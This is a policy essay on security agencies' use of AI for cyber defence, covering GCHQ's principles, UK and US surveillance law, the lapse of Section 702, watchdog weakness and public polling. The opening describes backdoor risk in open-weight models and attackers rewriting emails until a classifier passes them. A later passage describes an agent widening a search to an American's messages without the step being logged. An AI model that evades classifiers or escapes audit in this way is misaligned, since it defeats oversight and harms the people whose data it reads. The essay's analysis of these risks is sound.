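Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that an agency has already downloaded. The agency pays for chips and staff but not for the model, and it accepts weaker performance, for example at writing browser exploits if it uses Kimi K3. Some of the strongest open models are Chinese, which makes a hidden backdoor a bigger worry. Even if the model has no backdoor, an attacker who knows which one the agency uses can download the same model. Before sending a malicious email, the attacker can privately rewrite it thousands of times until the model classifies it as harmless.

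Building a national model gives a government the most control, because it can choose the training data and decide what the model refuses, but it is also the most expensive remedy. GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly cost $78 million to train, and a government would have to pay for a new model every year or so to keep up. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's entire £360 million in funding would cover about six training runs at that price, with nothing left for staff or failed experiments. A new laboratory would also attract foreign spies before it had built the defences that established companies are still working on. If its model was much weaker than those available to attackers, the government would be more independent but worse protected.

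For most agencies, a cheaper arrangement would be to use the best closed model they can get and keep a tested open-weight model on their own machines as a backup for work that can't stop. Sorting alarms needs a backup, but searching old code doesn't, because it can wait 18 days. An agency could switch to the backup for one day a month, with analysts checking its decisions, to find out what it misses before an emergency forces the switch.

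## Does the public trust security agencies to use AI, and who checks them?

Any AI model that an agency uses to sort its security alarms has to read records about ordinary people. To detect an intruder who has signed in as a finance officer, the model needs data on that officer's working hours, the servers she uses and perhaps her calendar. If the agency published its methods in detail, the next intruder could learn how to avoid detection. But an agency could also use this access to trace a journalist's contacts, and secrecy about its methods would hide the abuse. The public can't easily tell whether an agency is abusing its access, so public trust depends heavily on inspectors who can examine what the agency keeps secret.

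### What GCHQ promised in 2021

GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, published in 2021, set out how the agency meant to use AI. GCHQ promised to look for bias from the start of each project and to train its staff in AI ethics. It also said users without technical training should be able to see a system's margins of error. It planned an internal code of practice for developers and a way to escalate difficult cases.

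GCHQ's most important promise was that software would gather information and flag what seemed significant, but an analyst would decide what to do. It said AI was not yet good enough to be trusted with independent decisions based on predictions about individuals.

Cyber defence was different because it often has to work at machine speed. GCHQ pointed out that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for a person before blocking an attack. That is reasonable for a firewall, but an agent that locks a finance officer's account is acting on a judgement about her as well as defending the network. It's unclear whether GCHQ would want that agent to wait for a person.

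GCHQ also committed to two tests that it already applied to its other work, necessity and proportionality. An activity is necessary if it serves one of the agency's legal purposes and the agency could not reasonably expect to get the information another way. It is proportionate if its value justifies the intrusion and it interferes with privacy as little as possible.

If the server's log already shows the finance officer's account sending files to an address that criminals use, an agent doesn't need to open her calendar, and doing so would fail the necessity test. If the log is ambiguous, reading one day of her calendar might pass both tests. Copying every employee's calendar for the past five years to train a better detector would be much harder to justify.

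GCHQ says it makes this assessment before it trains or tests software on operational data, and again before it uses the software to analyse such data. The first assessment matters because training can use records about thousands of people who never set off an alarm.

But neither test involves a number, so two honest officials could reach different answers. The paper is also five years old. It described AI systems as able to handle only narrow, tightly defined problems with human support, which does not fit the models that got through Zero Energy well.

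### The law in Britain

To intercept communications, GCHQ needs a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which a minister must authorise and an independent Judicial Commissioner must approve. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also oversees the vulnerabilities GCHQ keeps secret, can audit GCHQ's assessments of whether its actions, including its use of AI, are necessary and proportionate. Outside experts on IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel help it understand new methods. Anyone who thinks an agency has spied on them unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. A committee of Parliament oversees the agencies' policy and spending.

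Parliament amended the Act in 2024 but kept the double approval for warrants. One change made it easier for the agencies to hold large datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Such datasets are useful for training AI, but officials and the public may disagree about which data meets that description.

Much of cyber defence doesn't need an interception warrant. An organisation can generally monitor its own network within limits set by regulations and data-protection law. Under Cyber Shield, a hospital's agent could therefore read the hospital's records as part of ordinary security work and pass a finding to the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. IPCO inspects how GCHQ uses its powers, and the Information Commissioner's Office deals with data protection. A patient whose details were in the finding might struggle to work out which body to complain to.

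### Section 702 in the United States

The main American dispute is about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The section let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone, email and cloud companies without a court order for each target. Instead, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the agencies' procedures once a year.

If the NSA targets a foreign hacker's email account, it also gets the messages of any American who wrote to him. The FBI can then search the collected data for that American's name without a warrant. Such searches sometimes help victims of hacking. Intelligence reports normally hide Americans' names, but officials often reveal them to warn organisations targeted by hackers, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

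They have also led to serious abuse. Locke Step's opinion article *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* cites a 2022 court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. Some were for people arrested at protests after the murder of George Floyd, and others were for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire. The latest run to 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

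Michigan Public (2026) quoted Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, as saying that the lapse was "clearly" not a horrific risk but that taking any avoidable risk was irresponsible. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that collection had not fallen substantially. He still wanted a quick renewal in case internet companies began refusing to cooperate, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

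Supporters of renewing FISA Section 702 hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Civil liberties groups object because Congress would then probably not vote separately on requiring a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. As of 18 November, it was undecided whether the bill would include the renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Either way, the collection can still cover foreigners abroad who use American email or cloud services, and the warrant proposal would not protect them.

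A warrant rule need not hinder cyber defence. An amendment that failed on a tied House vote in 2024 would have required warrants for searches, except when the search was for known signatures of cyber attacks or the person had consented. A company that wants help removing an intruder would have good reason to consent.

### The filters that escaped the audit

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved another year of collection but objected to some of the agencies' search tools. The ruling is secret, so what follows is based on press reports and statements from senators who know about it.

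The tools were filters that let an analyst narrow a broad set of intercepted messages to those of one American. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court decided that this amounted to a search for that person and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The filters had let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law has required since 2024. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing.

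An official fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling put the FBI's compliance rate in its searches for Americans at 98.9%. The Justice Department's inspector general had found a similar rate, 98.6%, for the year to April 2025. But *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that auditors could not have reviewed searches the filters never recorded.

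Suppose the FBI logged 10,000 searches, of which 9,890, or 98.9%, followed the rules. If analysts also used filters to make 2,000 unlogged searches that all broke the rules, the true rate would be 9,890 out of 12,000, or about 82%. The real number of unlogged searches isn't public and could be much smaller, but the published rate can't rule out a gap this large.

AI agents could make the problem worse. An agent investigating an intrusion might open a thousand messages, notice an American's name and then read everything that person wrote, all in response to one request. If the log contains only the request, an auditor won't see that the agent went from looking for a hacker to reading an American's messages. By the court's reported reasoning, that step should count as a search too.

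### A watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is supposed to tell Congress and the public whether American surveillance programmes respect people's rights. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

In January 2025 President Trump removed two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without cause (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). The chair was already leaving, so only one member, the Republican Beth Williams, remained. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work already approved.

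The two members sued, alleging that the aim of removing them was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning about the agencies' conduct, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. A judge ruled for them in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) let the government keep them off the board during the appeal, reasoning that wrongly shielding officials from the president's control harms the public interest.

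Their case was still before that court on 17 November 2026. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that their lawyer argued Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent when it moved the board out of the president's executive office. They may struggle to win, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that presidents can fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

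With one member left, the board (PCLOB) issued a staff report on 2 April 2026. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) found that the recent reforms were protecting privacy as intended. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) said it made a strong case for renewal, while Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the programme, dismissed it as the work of a former Trump appointee. The public can't compare the report with the court's secret ruling, issued 16 days earlier, though the staff may well have been careful and right.

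Even a full board would be a limited check on AI in cyber defence, since Congress set it up to review counter-terrorism programmes.

### American rules for AI itself

The most specific American rules for AI in national security are in a framework the Biden White House issued in October 2024. It prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. For other risky uses, it required agencies to assess the danger, test the system in realistic conditions, keep people involved in decisions and maintain an inventory of those uses.

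It's unclear how much of this the agencies still follow. President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025 and told officials to review the policies that came from it. That April, his budget office issued rules for the government's use of AI, but they exempt national security systems. During Anthropic's contract dispute, Dario Amodei complained that the law did not anticipate what AI can do with surveillance data. His complaint therefore applies to the rules on AI as well as those on interception.

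| Check | Main function | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Act (UK) | Requires a minister and a judge to approve interception | In force, with changes made in 2024 |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Inspects the agencies' use of their powers | Still part of the law |
| Section 702 (US) | Authorised collection from American companies and limited searches | Repealed; existing orders run to March 2027 |
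| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (US) | Approves procedures and hears cases about them | Still oversees the existing orders |
| PCLOB (US) | Reviews programmes and reports on them | One member in April, too few to start new projects |
| White House AI framework of 2024 (US) | Prohibits some uses and requires checks on others | Unclear |

### What people tell pollsters

*UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, draws on a representative survey of more than 3,000 British adults and a citizens' panel of 33.

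In the survey, 79% of respondents supported national security agencies collecting and processing personal data to investigate terrorism and serious crime, according to Biometric Update's *8 in 10 Brits support biometrics, personal data collection for national security*. Tech Monitor reported that 75% supported using such data to detect foreign spies and 28% opposed using it to train tools that predict people's behaviour.

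With a sample of that size, random error on the 79% figure would be only about 1.5 percentage points, so the question's wording probably matters much more. People think about what they might gain when a question mentions terrorism, and about what they would give up when it names a specific kind of data. For every dataset in the survey, even publicly available information, more than 20% opposed processing by national security agencies, according to EuropaWire (2025). Only 49% of people aged 18 to 34 supported the agencies processing public social media posts, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over. Some people evidently expect privacy where the law may give them little.

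The survey also found low public awareness of the agencies' work, so the 79% may reflect general goodwill more than a judgement about how the agencies handle data.

None of these figures directly measures support for AI in cyber defence. The question about foreign spies comes closest, but someone could want GCHQ to catch spies and still object to an AI agent reading their work calendar. Support may also depend on the surveillance method. *Public Feeling on Privacy Security Surveillance* (2015) concluded that people in Britain and the EU accepted smart CCTV and phone tracking more readily than deep packet inspection, in which equipment examines the contents of internet traffic. Some intrusion detectors work this way. People might accept it more readily if they were told it was looking for malware in a hospital's traffic, but that is a guess.

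American polls have shown less support, though on a different question. In an AP-NORC poll of about 1,700 adults in August 2021, 46% opposed the government reading, without a warrant, emails between people outside the United States in response to threats, and 27% were in favour. Ten years earlier, 47% were in favour and 30% opposed. The question was about foreigners' emails, which Section 702 was designed to collect, so more people might well have opposed searches of Americans' messages.

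In a spring 2025 Gallup survey about AI in general, 80% of about 3,100 American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. That result doesn't show whether people trust the NSA to follow such rules. Both polls predate the 2026 lapse and the secret ruling, so they can't show how the dispute has affected opinion.

### Does a machine intrude less than a person?

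Agencies have an appealing argument for letting software read personal data. Software doesn't recognise a neighbour or gossip about what it reads, and if it discards nearly everything, analysts see few people's records. A detector that examined 100 million events a day and produced 1,100 alerts would leave more than 99.99% of the events unseen by analysts. GCHQ's paper notes that some researchers expect AI to reduce intrusion for this reason.

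Other researchers fear the opposite, a concern GCHQ has also acknowledged. People who know that a machine reads everything may become more careful about what they write or whom they contact. Several systems together may also reveal more than any one of them. For example, one system might record that a finance officer left work early every Tuesday, and another that her phone was near a clinic.

Whether AI reduces the number of private messages that people read depends on how many they would have read without it. Ten analysts who each read 500 messages a day would read 5,000 in total. If a model scanned 50 million messages a day and flagged only 0.1% for human review, it would send analysts 50,000. If the agency hired enough analysts to read them all, people would read ten times as many private messages as before.

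That kind of expansion is likely because AI makes data easier to analyse. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*, which covered the launch of the Turing Institute's survey, warned that AI could let investigations cover far more people than was possible before. More than two dozen American civil liberties groups told Congress in November 2026 that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data at scale, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* The groups also want to stop the government from buying such data from brokers, which it can do without a warrant.

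The type of software also matters. An anomaly detector only scores an event, but a language model can read the finance officer's calendar and include in its summary that she has been seeing a cancer specialist. That detail may stay in the case file for years, although it had nothing to do with the intrusion.

The British public doesn't seem to find it very important whether a person or a machine processes their data. Neither the survey nor the citizens' panel showed a strong preference for either. An agency therefore shouldn't expect people to accept a new use of their data merely because software processes it.

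Machine reading seems less intrusive when it replaces human reading of the same records, the system discards what it doesn't need, and nobody can later search what it keeps for someone's name. Intrusion detection on an agency's own network could meet those conditions, but a searchable store of everyone's messages would not, even if few analysts used it.

### Showing results without showing methods

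Inspectors with security clearances, such as IPCO's, can examine an agency's methods without making them public. But they can review only what a system records, and they need enough staff to do so. The inspector general who checked the FBI's searches in October 2025 found that the bureau's auditing office was short of staff and about to be merged into another division, and could not conclude that the bureau's problems were "entirely in the past".

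Random sampling can also miss abuse. If an inspector picks 300 searches at random from 100,000 and finds nothing wrong, about 1,000 of them could still be improper. A handful of searches for a politician's rivals would probably escape such a check. The inspector would do better to look separately at searches for politicians, journalists and the analysts' own acquaintances.

Locke Step makes a related argument for warrants, which is that they leave a sworn record that can be checked later, while a search without a warrant leaves at most a log entry. The FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, contained 17 significant errors and omissions even though a judge had approved them. An inspector general could find those errors because agents had sworn to the facts in writing.

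Outsiders could also judge an agency if it published its error rates. The agency could keep its detection rates secret and still report how many accounts its agents examined, how many they locked by mistake and how long each mistake took to correct. These figures would show the harm done to innocent people while giving an intruder almost no help in getting in.

Any published figures would have to come with definitions. The PCLOB report put the agencies' targeting compliance above 99.8%, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026). That figure measures whether the agencies chose their foreign targets properly, not whether anyone searched an American's messages without approval. *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence's office has published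 annual surveillance statistics for 13 years. Supporters and critics of Section 702 still disagree on what the numbers show about the 56 changes Congress made in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain*.

Delayed disclosure suits secrets that lose their value over time. Once an agency has replaced a detector, it could describe how the old one worked and what it got wrong. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of each day's search log immediately. If the agency later released the log or showed it to an inspector, the hash would reveal any tampering since publication, but not searches that the system never recorded.

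Any delay in disclosing a ruling also has to end. The government had 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify the March ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. By 27 October it had done neither, while it was asking Congress to renew the law. Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff asked why anyone should trust the administration to respect the programme's other limits if it ignored this one, according to Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*.

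Congress could enforce the deadline in the next version of Section 702, for example by barring searches for information about Americans until the latest ruling is public. Intelligence officials would object that a slow declassification office could then delay the investigation of a real attack. Exempting searches that a hacking victim had agreed to would solve much of that problem.
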